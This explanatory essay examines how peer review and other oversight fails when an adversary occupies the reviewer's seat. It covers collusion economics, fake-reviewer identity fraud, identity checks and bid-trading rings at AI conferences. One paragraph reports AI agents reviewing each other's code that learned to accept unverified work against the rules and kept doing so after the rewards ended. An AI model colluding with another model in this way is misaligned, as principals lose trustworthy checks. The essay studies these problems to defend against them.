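# How adversaries subvert oversight by taking over the reviewer's role

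## What reviewers do, and how taking their place differs from deceiving them

Journals, software projects, investors and regulators all depend on reviewers, people or systems whose verdict decides whether others can publish, release or trust a piece of work. Suppose a scientist wants to publish a forged experimental result. She can forge it so well that an honest referee reads the paper carefully and finds nothing wrong. Or she can arrange to write the referee's report herself, in which case even a clumsy forgery will do, because nobody who would object sees it. Better referees help against the first method but not the second.

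In scientific publishing, authors have taken over their own review in many documented cases, and related schemes have occurred in open-source software, auditing and regulation. AI developers now face the problem too, because they use AI models to check other models' work and have a say in which outsiders test their systems.

### The parties and the steps

Any review involves three parties. The reviewed party is the author, company or AI system whose work is being judged. The reviewer judges that work on behalf of the principal, such as a journal's readers or the public. The principal needs a reviewer because it lacks the time, skill or access to check the work itself, and for the same reasons it cannot easily check the reviewer.

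Academic AI conferences show the steps clearly because they are so large that organisers must run each step as a separate procedure. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Organisers recruit reviewers, often through an open call with an online form, and verify each applicant's expertise, mostly from the publications the applicant lists. Reviewers bid for the submissions they would like to read, and organisers assign papers using an algorithm that combines these bids with each reviewer's publication record. After the reviewers judge the papers, the organisers decide which to accept, taking roughly 15 to 25% of them.

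A further step, the re-check, usually happens only when something looks wrong. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, describes one version in *What to do if you suspect peer review manipulation* (2018). The journal writes to the named reviewer at an organisational address, asks whether they also use the address on file, and asks for details of the manuscript that a real reviewer would know.

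An adversary can attack any of these steps, and a failure at an early step affects the later ones. A large AI conference may have to place thousands of reviewers within days, and Shah and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to get verified proof of identity from them all (their investigation found 94 false reviewer profiles). Many conferences import the previous year's reviewer list, so an impostor who gets in once may receive an invitation every year after. In other fields, different parties carry out these steps. For example, a company that hires its own auditor recruits and assigns the reviewer itself before the audit begins.

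### Tirole's model of collusion

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published what is now the standard economic account of what happens when a reviewer and the party under review secretly make a deal without the principal's knowledge. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper that preceded the article, illustrates it with a workshop. A worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The owner cannot tell good pieces from faulty ones on delivery, so he hires a supervisor to inspect a sample. The supervisor reports how many faulty pieces the sample contains, but he can always report fewer than he found.

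If the worker and supervisor have no private dealings, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage that does not depend on the report. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the owner can dock the worker's pay for the faults. This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. Every reported fault costs the worker money, but a supervisor on a flat wage loses nothing by leaving it out, so a very small bribe is enough to persuade him, and the two can split the saving. In this deliberately stark example, the supervisor becomes useless and the owner would do better not to hire one. The owner's position improves if the true quality shows up later in some visible result, because he can then tie the supervisor's pay to it.

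Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later adapted the model to regulators who may find proof that a firm's costs are lower than the firm admits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written when Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, gives the condition in a simple form. Write G for what the reviewed party gains if an unwelcome finding stays hidden, and s for what the principal pays the reviewer for disclosing it. The two have reason to collude when

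G > s,

since any bribe between s and G leaves both of them better off. "Bribe" here covers any favour, including a well-paid job later on. If acceptance is worth $10,000 to an author and a journal pays $500 for a documented fault, there is a great deal of room for a deal. The principal can raise s, which costs money, or it can lower G by letting less hang on the verdict. Laffont and Tirole's regulator lowers G by reimbursing more of the firm's costs, which weakens the firm's incentive to economise but also leaves it less to hide.

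Conference referees volunteer, so s is close to zero. Conscience and the risk of exposure protect the review. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) includes both in the condition. Its monitor earns a wage w, loses it with probability q if she files a false report, and bears a private cost η for lying. She takes a bribe only if it exceeds qw + η. For a monitor without scruples (η = 0), the wage that rules out every bribe is G/q. If the gain G is $10,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, that wage is $100,000, and doubling the chance of detection halves it. This is the economic argument for a back-check, a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases that a reviewer has already judged.

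Ortner and Chassang also show that a principal can sometimes save more than half the cost of honest monitoring by randomising the monitor's wage and hiding the amount from the person under investigation. A briber who does not know the monitor's price will sometimes offer too little. But the result depends on how scruples vary among monitors, and for some distributions randomising the wage does harm.

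Much collusion probably isn't a purchase, though the model makes it look like one. Tirole expected most hidden payments to be something other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises mostly sided with their workers and told management little about their shops. Tirole also argued that long relationships make such coalitions easier to maintain, which would explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate their civil servants.

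Collusion can also continue after the reward for it ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of AI agents check each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after seeing a complete log, but a limit on message length made it impossible to send one. The agents were rewarded for accepting, and they came to do so without the log. After Cahyono told them that the rewards had ended, pairs running on three different models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Wiping both agents' memory ended the habit completely. Waiving this rule is less serious than approving work they knew to be bad, and once complete logs could get through, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of planted faulty work. Still, a principal who stops the rewards cannot assume that the reviewers will go back to checking.

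### Occupying the reviewer role

Occupying the reviewer role means gaining control over a reviewer's verdict by being, choosing, buying or directing the reviewer. It takes four forms:

- Impersonation: the adversary reviews under an invented identity or a real person's stolen one.
- Infiltration: someone earns a genuine position of trust, for instance as an editor or a software maintainer, in order to abuse it later.
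- Trading or selling verdicts: members of a review ring give one another favourable reviews, or a reviewer takes money or favours for one.
- Capture: a reviewer acquires a lasting tilt towards the reviewed party because he depends on it for pay, posts, information or access.

Capture fits the definition least neatly, because there may be no bargain, the reviewer may be sincere, and he may still reject flagrantly bad work. The reviewed party's control is then a matter of degree. According to the Academy's summary, supervisors in Tirole's model tend to become advocates for the people they supervise, passing on only the information that helps those people.

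Deception works by changing a reviewer's beliefs about the work, while taking over the reviewer's role doesn't depend on those beliefs. If shown clear proof of a fault just before the verdict, a deceived reviewer would reject the work, but one who had sold the verdict would still approve it. An impersonator does lie, but to the editor, about a name and an email address. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) makes the same distinction in *Best Practices for Peer Reviewer Selection and Contact*, which defines peer review manipulation as deceiving an editor into sending out an invitation such that the author or a related third party can "determine or control the contents of the review".

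### Coercion, carelessness and conflicts of interest

A threat can change a reviewer's verdict just as a bribe can. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead"), model bribes and punishments as separate tools for groups that want to influence officials. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a misbehaving agent who can credibly threaten to retaliate against anyone who informs on him. A bribed reviewer profits from the arrangement and will help hide it, whereas a coerced one would often talk if it were safe. Keeping the source of a complaint secret therefore helps against coercion but does little about bribery.

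Raising officials' pay to deter bribery can make coercion worse. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian municipal governments, found that raising politicians' pay led to a significant increase in criminal attacks on them. The better-paid politicians were also more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, so higher pay seems to have deterred bribery as intended and led criminals to use violence instead.

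Carelessness is harder to distinguish from a takeover of the reviewer's role, at least from outside. A reviewer who skims a paper and misses the fault has made no corrupt deal. But *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from one in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand to stop looking. A supervisor who has agreed not to look has no finding to suppress, and leaves the same thin record as a lazy one. WAME tells editors to be wary of reviews that arrive extremely fast, or that are very positive and superficial, but haste would explain those signs as well as fraud would. WAME suggests getting one more independent review, which is useful in either case.

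An undisclosed conflict of interest is a reason to distrust a reviewer's verdict, but it does not mean the author controls that verdict. WAME advises editors to avoid choosing reviewers who have written with the authors in roughly the past ten years, work at the same institution, or have another stake for or against the paper. A former co-author who conceals the connection has broken the rules but may still judge the paper honestly. A rival who conceals a grudge also has a conflict, but the author does not control that rival's verdict.

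### Two hard cases

An author who suggests a real but friendly reviewer influences the assignment without taking over the reviewer's role. The editor can refuse the suggestion, and a friendly expert who finds a fatal error may still report it. Journals often invite authors to suggest reviewers, and COPE's *How to recognise potential manipulation of the peer review process* (2017) lists authors among the ordinary sources of names, along with the editor and reviewers who have declined. In a small field, the author may know better than anyone else who is competent to review the paper.

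Suggesting a friend as a reviewer becomes taking the reviewer's place if the author and friend have agreed on the verdict, or if the editor accepts whatever names are suggested, because the author is then choosing the reviewers. The same is true if the friend never receives the paper. *When reviewing goes wrong*, an Elsevier article, describes authors who name real, suitable authorities but supply email addresses that lead back to themselves. Under WAME's rules, which match these boundaries fairly closely, editors should get contact details from an independent source and use at least one reviewer the author did not suggest.

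The other case is a reviewer who lets the author draft the report. The editor has invited the right person at the right address, so this does not strictly meet WAME's definition, which requires that someone deceive the editor into sending the invitation. But the author determines the contents of the review, and if the reviewer signs it without checking, the author has taken the reviewer's place. This can happen without any payment. Even if the paper is sound, the journal has published it without review. A reviewer who asks the author for a technical summary, tests it against the paper and remains ready to reject the paper is still reviewing it, though an editor who sees only the finished report would struggle to tell the difference.

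### What a seat is worth

Suppose three reviewers judge a bad item independently, and each catches the fault with probability 0.6. If any one of them can block the item, it passes only when all three miss the fault, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. An adversary who takes one of the three seats raises that to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If two approvals out of three are enough, the item passes when at least two reviewers miss the fault. An adversary in one seat supplies one of those approvals, so only one of the other two reviewers has to miss it.

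| Seats occupied | Passes if any reviewer can block | Passes if two approvals suffice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| One | 16% | 64% |
| Two | 40% | 100% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

If any one reviewer can block an item, a single honest reviewer still stops 60% of bad items, even when both colleagues are corrupt. Under majority rule, the two corrupt reviewers outvote the honest one. But the stricter rule also lets an adversary who controls just one reviewer's seat block a competitor's good paper every time.

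The same arithmetic can be used to compare deceiving reviewers with occupying their seats. To match the 40% pass rate that comes from occupying two seats, a forger relying on skill alone would have to cut each reviewer's chance of catching the fault from 60% to about 26%. The friendly reviewer who catches faults half as often as a stranger raises the pass rate under the blocking rule from 6.4% to 11.2%, exactly halfway to the rate with one occupied seat.

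These figures all assume that honest reviewers err independently. If they all miss the same faults for the same reason, the item passes 40% of the time even when the adversary holds no seat. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns of this kind of correlated failure among supervising AI models.

### Why assignment is worth more

An adversary who takes a reviewer's place on one paper has to do it again for the next, but one who controls the assignments can choose every reviewer on every paper. Suppose five reviewers in a pool of 100 work for the adversary. If the organisers draw three reviewers at random and any of them can block a paper, a bad paper's chance of passing rises only from 6.4% to 7.9%, because the five are seldom drawn. If the adversary makes the assignments, it can pick three of its own five reviewers, and the bad paper always passes.

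The assigner may not need accomplices, because someone who knows the pool can pick honest reviewers who are lenient or lack the relevant expertise. If each of the three independently has a 0.3 probability of catching the fault, the item passes 34.3% of the time, and an identity check would find nothing wrong. At many journals, the handling editor both chooses a paper's reviewers and decides on acceptance, so they can overrule an inconvenient report. A small group of editors at the journal PLOS ONE, for instance, handled a disproportionate share of the papers it later retracted.

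Adversaries who hold no such post try to manipulate the assignment. Shah and colleagues describe dishonest researchers who bid for their own papers under a false identity, or who tune a reviewer profile or the text of a paper until the matching algorithm pairs the two. Some conferences have responded by adding randomness to the assignment. In the example above, an adversary who controlled twenty of the hundred reviewers would get a bad item through only 14% of the time under a fully random draw, less often than with a single guaranteed seat. Shah and colleagues still ask for stronger measures. A random draw also offers no protection if the person running it can discard the result.

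## Posing as a reviewer under a false or stolen identity

Some journals let authors suggest reviewers by entering a few names with an email address for each. If the editor accepts a name, the journal's software sends an invitation to that address, and whoever opens it can log in and review the paper. Most publishers require little more than a working email address from people who submit or review papers, according to the *Trusted Identity Academic Publishing Report* (2024) from STM, the publishers' trade association.

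### Authors who reviewed their own papers

In 2012 Claudiu Supuran, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry*, noticed that reviews of papers by Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean medicinal-plant researcher, kept coming back within 24 hours. The reviews looked ordinary, mostly favourable with some suggestions for improvement. Supuran confronted Moon, who admitted writing many of them.

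The journal's publisher, Informa Healthcare, explained the method in Retraction Watch's *Korean plant compound researcher faked email addresses* (2012). Moon suggested some real scientists as reviewers, whom an editor could find online, but supplied email accounts he had created himself. He made up other reviewers. Colleagues with access to the accounts wrote some of the reviews. Moon later denied encouraging his friends to review the papers and said the editors should have confirmed who the reviewers were. Informa conceded in its retraction notice that the editors should have done so.

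Informa retracted 28 papers. Retraction Watch's *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails* reports that 20 of them came from a single journal, whose editor resigned. The 35 in the title includes seven earlier retractions for other reasons. Informa relied partly on Moon's own account to identify the 28, giving him a list of his papers and asking which ones he had affected. Informa also told its editors to use at least one reviewer the author had not suggested, and to write to institutional addresses where they could.

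A larger case began in May 2013, when an author told Ali Nayfeh, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, that two people claiming to be his reviewers had emailed him. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two used Gmail. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to both the Gmail addresses and the institutional addresses of the scientists named. One scientist replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field. The investigation that followed, described in Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a reprint of a 2014 report, took 14 months and involved about 20 SAGE staff. They traced what each account had written or reviewed and compared the wording of reviews, the reference lists and the turnaround times, some only a few minutes. They found 130 suspicious accounts.

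SAGE retracted 60 papers from one journal in 2014 because of tampered reviews, involvement in a ring of authors who cited one another, or both. Peter Chen, an engineer at a university in Taiwan, co-authored nearly all of them, and Higher Ed Dive reports that he reviewed his own work under an alias at least once. Chen and the journal's editor, Ali Nayfeh, resigned. Taiwan's education minister also resigned, though Chen said he had added the minister's name to five papers without the minister's knowledge. For most of the 60 papers, the journal had used only reviewers nominated by the authors, so an impostor could write every review of a paper. The journal continued to accept authors' suggestions, with more safeguards.

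People other than authors can also plant false reviewers. In 2012 someone broke into an editor's account at *Optics & Laser Technology* and assigned papers to fake reviewers. Elsevier retracted 11 papers and invited the authors, whom it did not implicate, to resubmit. COPE describes three guest editors who ran nine false reviewer accounts between them.

### Twenty-six invented mathematicians

Moon's invented reviewers had no careers behind them, but one paper mill, a business that produces and sells fraudulent or worthless research papers, gave the people it invented publication records. In *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*, Kersjes, who works for Springer Nature, analysed 55 articles that the mill placed in four of the publisher's mathematics journals between September 2013 and August 2020. Kersjes identified 26 invented people by checking with the institutions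 they claimed to belong to.

The mill first got two of these people published as co-authors. It then submitted papers by new invented authors and suggested the published ones as reviewers. Each acceptance gave the mill another published author to suggest as a reviewer. Submissions grew from two in 2013 to a peak of 12 in 2016. Thirteen of the 26 became published authors, and editors invited these 13 to review 68 times, compared with 25 times for the other 13. Their publication records probably helped, though the mill also chose whom to suggest and how often. In 48 of the 55 articles, the mill cited at least two papers by its other invented authors.

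An editor who looked up one of these reviewers would have found real articles in real journals, perhaps including the editor's own. In Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015), a Springer spokesperson said that some journals might start asking for a suggested reviewer's institutional address or Scopus ID, a number that a large publication database assigns to authors. But an invented author with papers in the database can have a Scopus ID too, and the mill's busiest year came after that announcement.

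The universities could have exposed the scheme at any time. Smut Clyde (2020), a pseudonymous investigator of research fraud, reports that two untraceable authors in three of the same journals, "Ikudol Miyamoto" and "Beatriz Ychussie", were exposed when Nagoya University and Roskilde University denied having them.

### Reviews signed with real scientists' names

An adversary who poses as a real scientist doesn't have to invent a track record for the reviewer. Elsevier has retracted about 50 papers from *Science of the Total Environment* because someone had reviewed them under real scientists' names without their consent, according to an El País article quoted in *Schneider Shorts 5.12.2025* (Schneider, 2025). The corresponding author, the Brazilian biologist Guilherme Malafaia, had suggested the reviewers.

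Pesquisa FAPESP's *Use of fake email addresses leads to retraction of 45 articles* gives the fullest account. Malafaia says the journal required him to suggest six reviewers for each manuscript. The email addresses he supplied for three of the scientists were false. Editors sent dozens of manuscripts to these addresses and received well-written, favourable reports. One of the journal's editors eventually alerted Elsevier's integrity team. In 2024 Elsevier contacted Michael Bertram, a toxicologist in Sweden, who learned that he had supposedly reviewed about 30 manuscripts from a Gmail account he did not recognise.

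Malafaia denies writing the reviews or knowing that the addresses were false. He says he copied the addresses from a Chinese publishing platform more than ten years earlier and can no longer find the page. In response to his complaint to COPE, Elsevier said it accused him only of providing the addresses. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the reviews.

Other reviewers, chosen by the editors, had also read these papers. Malafaia compared the language of the reviews and argued that the false ones had brought him no advantage, and that retraction was too harsh. Elsevier retracted the papers anyway, saying it had lost confidence in them. In a case at another publisher, Frontiers, someone used a false address to pose as Alaa El-Din Bekhit, a food scientist in New Zealand, on five papers. Retraction Watch's *Food scientist impersonated as an editor and reviewer in Frontiers articles* (2025)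 reports that Frontiers reassessed all five, retracted one, which contained duplicated images, and kept the other four with Bekhit's name removed. Frontiers' policy spares authors whose work is sound, but if the worst outcome for a sound paper is a late correction, an author confident in the work has little to lose by faking a review.

Editors can detect a stolen name by getting a reviewer's contact details from an independent source, as WAME advises. In March 2017 Arnab Bhattacharya, an editor at the *Journal of Crystal Growth*, used this method to contact three reviewers an author had suggested, and all three said the accounts were not theirs. Elsevier, the journal's publisher, still kept accepting that author's papers for more than a year, Retraction Watch found.

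### The OpenReview investigation

After the Moon case, publishers increasingly treated a university email address as a sign that a reviewer was genuine. Impostors adapted, and in August 2025 Shah and colleagues reported 94 false profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers, the people who oversee a group of reviewers. Staff of OpenReview, a nonprofit whose software runs the review process for most leading AI conferences, found the profiles during investigations at several conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025.

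Impostors signed up with other researchers' names, affiliations and publications, but gave email addresses they controlled themselves. The organisers checked whether applicants' publications qualified them to review, and the impostors passed because the publications were the work of real scientists. Some impostors ran several false profiles to improve their chances of reviewing their own papers, and others traded favourable reviews with an accomplice.

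All 94 profiles had a confirmed email address, meaning that someone had clicked a link OpenReview sent there. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and two used the ".edu" domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses with names of their choice. In many of the cases, a dishonest researcher with a university account had created an alias resembling a colleague's name, or could have asked an accomplice at another university to do so. The domain then matched the claimed affiliation, so comparing the two would not expose the impostor.

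When organisers import last year's reviewer list, an impostor already on it can remain a reviewer without facing the tighter checks that now apply to new recruits.

Shah and colleagues do not estimate how common the fraud is. OpenReview's staff found the 94 profiles, but how many they missed is unknown. In an interview with Retraction Watch, Shah guessed that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake, which would mean 50 at a conference with 10,000 reviewers. His co-author Andrew McCallum called 94 a relatively small number among thousands of legitimate reviewers. Shah also said that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they could do any real damage, so the investigation is much stronger evidence that impostors get into reviewer pools than that they get bad papers accepted.

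### What identity checks can establish

A check on a reviewer can establish three separate things: that somebody reads the mail sent to an address (control), that the reader is a particular person with that person's training and record (identity), and that the reader is independent of the author. Clicking a confirmation link proves only control, and Moon could have done it for every reviewer he invented.

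| Check | Control of an address | Identity | Independence | Burden on honest reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Yes | Only if the university polices aliases | No | Excludes or delays retired and unaffiliated people |
| ORCID login | Control of the ORCID account | Only if a trusted body has confirmed the details | No | Slight, but not every employer confirms details |
| Link to earlier papers | Yes, if the same account submitted them | Continuity with the earlier author, who may be invented | No | Excludes newcomers and people who have lost old accounts |
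| Vouching | No | As reliable as the person vouching | No | Excludes people without contacts |
| Identity document | No | Yes, for a legal name | No | Costs privacy and excludes people without accepted papers |

Requiring an institutional email address is the most familiar check, and its failure is the best documented. It also excludes honest people. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers have no institutional address and that others strongly prefer not to use theirs. There is also no agreed list of trusted domains. A retired scientist who still reviews asked, in a comment on Retraction Watch's article, where such a rule would leave people like them. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) uses a milder version for 2026. According to ECCV's *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile*, new profiles with an institutional address become active automatically,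 while those without one can wait up to two weeks for moderation. The impostors who used 92 university addresses would have qualified for automatic activation.

ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number, but it does not verify who registers or stop one person from registering twice. Its newer "trust markers" provide more assurance because an outside body confirms a claim in the record, as when a university confirms that the researcher works there. That assurance depends on how reliable the outside body is.

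Requiring reviewers to log in through the account that submitted the papers listed in their profile works well against stolen names, because an impostor can copy a scientist's publication list but cannot use the scientist's account. Computer science lacks much of the infrastructure for this check. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, took a step towards it by asking authors to create an ORCID identifier and link it to their OpenReview profile, as Post (2026) announced in *New ORCID iD based author representation*. The purpose was to tell apart authors with the same name. But the login check would not have stopped the Springer Nature mill, which had itself submitted the papers of the people it invented.

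In a vouching system, an established researcher vouches for a newcomer, as the preprint server arXiv already requires for some new authors. Shah and colleagues want to penalise the person who vouched as well as the impostor, because otherwise a ring could vouch for its own members without consequence. Vouching also leaves a newcomer owing a favour to a senior colleague whose papers they may later have to judge.

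A passport is much better evidence of identity. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) lists a passport or driving licence among the options in STM's proposed framework, though STM's representatives describe passports as a last resort. A passport proves the holder's name but not that the holder wrote the papers listed under that name, which matters when many researchers share it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026), using trust markers or government documents in editorial work is still a concept that needs research and testing.

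Organisers need to know who their reviewers are, but if those records leak, an adversary can use them to find reviewers to bribe or threaten. During the review period for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, someone exploited a weakness in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR (2026) immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment.

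None of these checks establishes independence, since a correctly identified reviewer may still have agreed on the verdict with the author. ChronosHub's slides on the STM framework list individual identity, evidence of academic work and accountability as things to verify, and a colluding friend could satisfy all three. Organisers still have to verify identity first, because they need to know who a reviewer is before they can compare the reviewer's past co-authors and employers with the author's. Someone with two slightly different profiles can evade conflict-of-interest rules, so Shah and colleagues also call for platforms to find and merge duplicates.

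### Profiles that AI can produce cheaply

The mathematics mill needed papers in real journals before editors treated the people it invented as established reviewers. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) created an AI author, Rachel So, who was invited to review without any journal papers. A language model with a search tool for real references wrote her papers, each about ten pages long. Publishers and preprint servers bar AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar indexed them, and made a Google Scholar profile for her. The first paper appeared on March 11, 2025. On August 16, ten days before the first documented citation of any of her papers, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript.

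They declined the invitation, so nobody learned whether the journal would have discovered the false identity before a review went in. This was also a single invitation to one invented author, whose papers were on a fashionable subject in the field, AI in academic publishing. But the editor apparently did not notice that every paper said its author was an "AI scientist", a disclosure that someone trying to deceive the journal would have left out.

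Rachel So would pass the table's check on control of an address, and would probably pass one that tied her to her earlier papers, since her creators had posted all of them. She would fail a passport check. Her creators could also have submitted a paper to the journal and suggested her as its reviewer, as the mathematics mill did with the reviewers it invented.

Ordinary journals also still publish articles by invented authors. Schneider describes several review articles from 2025, published by Elsevier and Taylor & Francis among others, whose supposed Ukrainian authors he and other investigators consider fictional. He suspects that AI generated some of the names. The articles seem to exist mainly to cite other people's work, but they also give their invented authors the kind of publication record that got the mathematics mill its invitations.

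Investigators have often exposed impostors by examining the text of their reviews. SAGE compared the wording of reviews, and the publisher Hindawi found duplicated text in reviews when it uncovered a later group of manipulators. With AI, an impostor can easily produce a different, competent-sounding report for every paper. Editors also can't treat machine-written text as a sign of a false reviewer, because many genuine reviewers now use AI against the rules. Shah, scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, another large AI conference, told The Transmitter that instructions hidden in submissions had caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

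Checks that require a reply from someone the impostor doesn't control should hold up better. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* recounts how, in August 2025, someone submitted a paper by the economist Ariel Karlinsky to a conference in Moldova, using his name and a plausible email address. Karlinsky found out because the organisers sent their acceptance to the university address printed in the paper. If the name had been invented, the organisers would have had to ask the university whether the person existed, as Kersjes did.

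Such enquiries take staff time, but they can be useful without being foolproof. The Scholarly Kitchen argues that paper mills depend on generating identities cheaply and automatically, so even a small extra cost per identity could help deter them. AI has made publications and fluent reviews easier to produce, but it has been less help to impostors who need a university to confirm their employment or an account that submitted papers ten years ago. However, a first-year student or a researcher without an employer may also lack this evidence.

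## Reviewers who trade or sell favourable verdicts

Identity checks miss deals between authors and genuine reviewers. In computer science, these deals are mostly trades, in which authors who also serve as reviewers favour one another's papers. A trade works only if the traders review each other's papers, so they have to influence which papers they are assigned.

### How conferences match reviewers to papers

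Large AI conferences assign papers using software that scores every pairing of a reviewer and a paper, based on the reviewer's bid for the paper and how closely its text resembles the reviewer's own publications. The software then finds the assignment with the highest total score, while limiting each reviewer's workload and excluding declared conflicts of interest.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, give the formula that AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, used to match 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. It raises text similarity, a number between 0 and 1, to a power set by the bid:

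score = similarity^e

The exponent e is 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". When similarity is below 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score. Suppose a specialist has a similarity of 0.7 to a paper and enters no bid, while someone from a neighbouring field has a similarity of 0.3 and bids "eager". The specialist scores 0.70 and the outsider 0.74, so the outsider ranks higher.

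Organisers give bids heavy weight when assigning papers because they want reviewers who are willing as well as qualified. At AAAI 2021, reviewers received papers they had bid on positively 77.4% of the time, according to *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022). At AAAI 2026, more than half of the reviewers who had made any positive bid received only papers they had bid on. But reviewers give up nothing by bidding, and nobody checks whether their interest is genuine.

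### From rings of colleagues to public recruitment

In June 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described in Communications of the ACM how a review ring had operated at an unnamed AI conference. The members told one another the titles of their submissions, although the conference hid authors' names from reviewers. They concealed their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They wrote very positive reviews and may also have privately lobbied the area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers. They occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered and whom they thought they could influence. Some changed their display names while the reviewers discussed a paper, perhaps to avoid a reputation for defending weak work.

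Littman was relaying the findings of programme chairs who had investigated, and he left out the details an outsider would need to check them. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that many more scholars had contacted Littman after he published. Littman wrote partly because of a case in computer architecture, where a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring. Littman hoped publicity would help people get out of rings in which senior colleagues had trapped them.

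Conference decisions are inconsistent enough that even one friendly reviewer is valuable. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, two committees independently judged the same sample of papers, and one rejected almost 60% of those the other accepted. This inconsistency also makes an undeserved acceptance hard to tell from luck.

The members of Littman's rings apparently knew each other, but *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) documents strangers recruiting one another on public social platforms. A typical post names a conference and a research area and proposes that each person bid on the other's paper and, if assigned it, give it a high score. Xing and Brian reproduce three such threads, translated and paraphrased to prevent tracing, but do not count how many exist. Separately, the organisers of AAAI's 2027 conference told members in August that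 they had received reports and supporting evidence of people apparently coordinating bids elsewhere (AAAI, 2026). NeurIPS also acknowledges, in its 2026 handbook, a small number of deceptive bidders in past years. The practice clearly exists, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common it is.

Strangers are harder for a conference to keep from reviewing each other's work than colleagues are, because they have no shared employer or co-authored papers that would count as a conflict of interest. They also have much less reason to trust each other.

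### Why a trade between strangers should collapse

Xing and Brian model a trade as a game with four stages: a recruitment post, an exchange of paper numbers, the bids and the reviews. The last stage determines the rest. Suppose Anna and Ben have each received the other's paper. An inflated review from Ben is worth b to Anna. Writing one for Ben costs her c, which is the extra effort of writing praise that will survive discussion with honest reviewers, plus the expected punishment (the chance of getting caught times the penalty). Anna's payoffs are:

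| | Ben inflates | Ben reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Anna inflates | b − c | −c |
| Anna reviews honestly | b | 0 |

Anna is better off by c if she reviews honestly, whatever Ben does. The benefit b depends on Ben's decision about her paper, which her review of his paper does not affect. Ben is in the same position, so both review honestly, even though both would gain from trading if b is greater than c. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making b larger does not change the outcome. If both expect honest reviews, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, reveal a paper number or answer the post, so a one-time trade with no later consequences should never start.

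People do post in recruitment groups, so something must deter cheating. Xing and Brian point out that authors see the reviews of their own papers, that major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and that recruitment groups last from one deadline to the next, so members can name a partner who broke a deal. The traders therefore deal with one another over many review rounds.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower for someone who is impatient or doubts that the partnership will last. Suppose each trader stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. Then trading in every round is worth

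(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − δ).

A cheat collects b once, saves the cost c and gets nothing afterwards. Trading holds when (b − c)/(1 − δ) is at least b, which rearranges to

δ ≥ c/b.

If b = 10 and c = 4, the traders keep their bargain when δ is at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, trading for ever is worth 6/0.6 = 10, the same as cheating once. If an AI model drafts the review and the saved effort cuts c to 2, the threshold falls to 0.2. A trader whose δ is 0.3 would have cheated when she had to write the review herself, but now keeps the bargain, although the rewards and penalties haven't changed. Authors can save their partner the same effort by drafting the review themselves, in which case there may be no machine-written text to detect.

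Xing and Brian's own threshold also allows for the fact that a trader uses up a bid, at a cost c_b, and that a bid succeeds in getting the partner's paper only with probability ρ. The expected gain per round is then ρb and the expected cost is ρc + c_b. Dividing the cost by the gain gives

δ* = c/b + c_b/(ρb).

If a bid costs 0.2 and succeeds 30% of the time, the second term adds about 0.07, and the thresholds in the example become 0.47 and 0.27. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, they rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Making bids less likely to succeed therefore makes trading harder to sustain.

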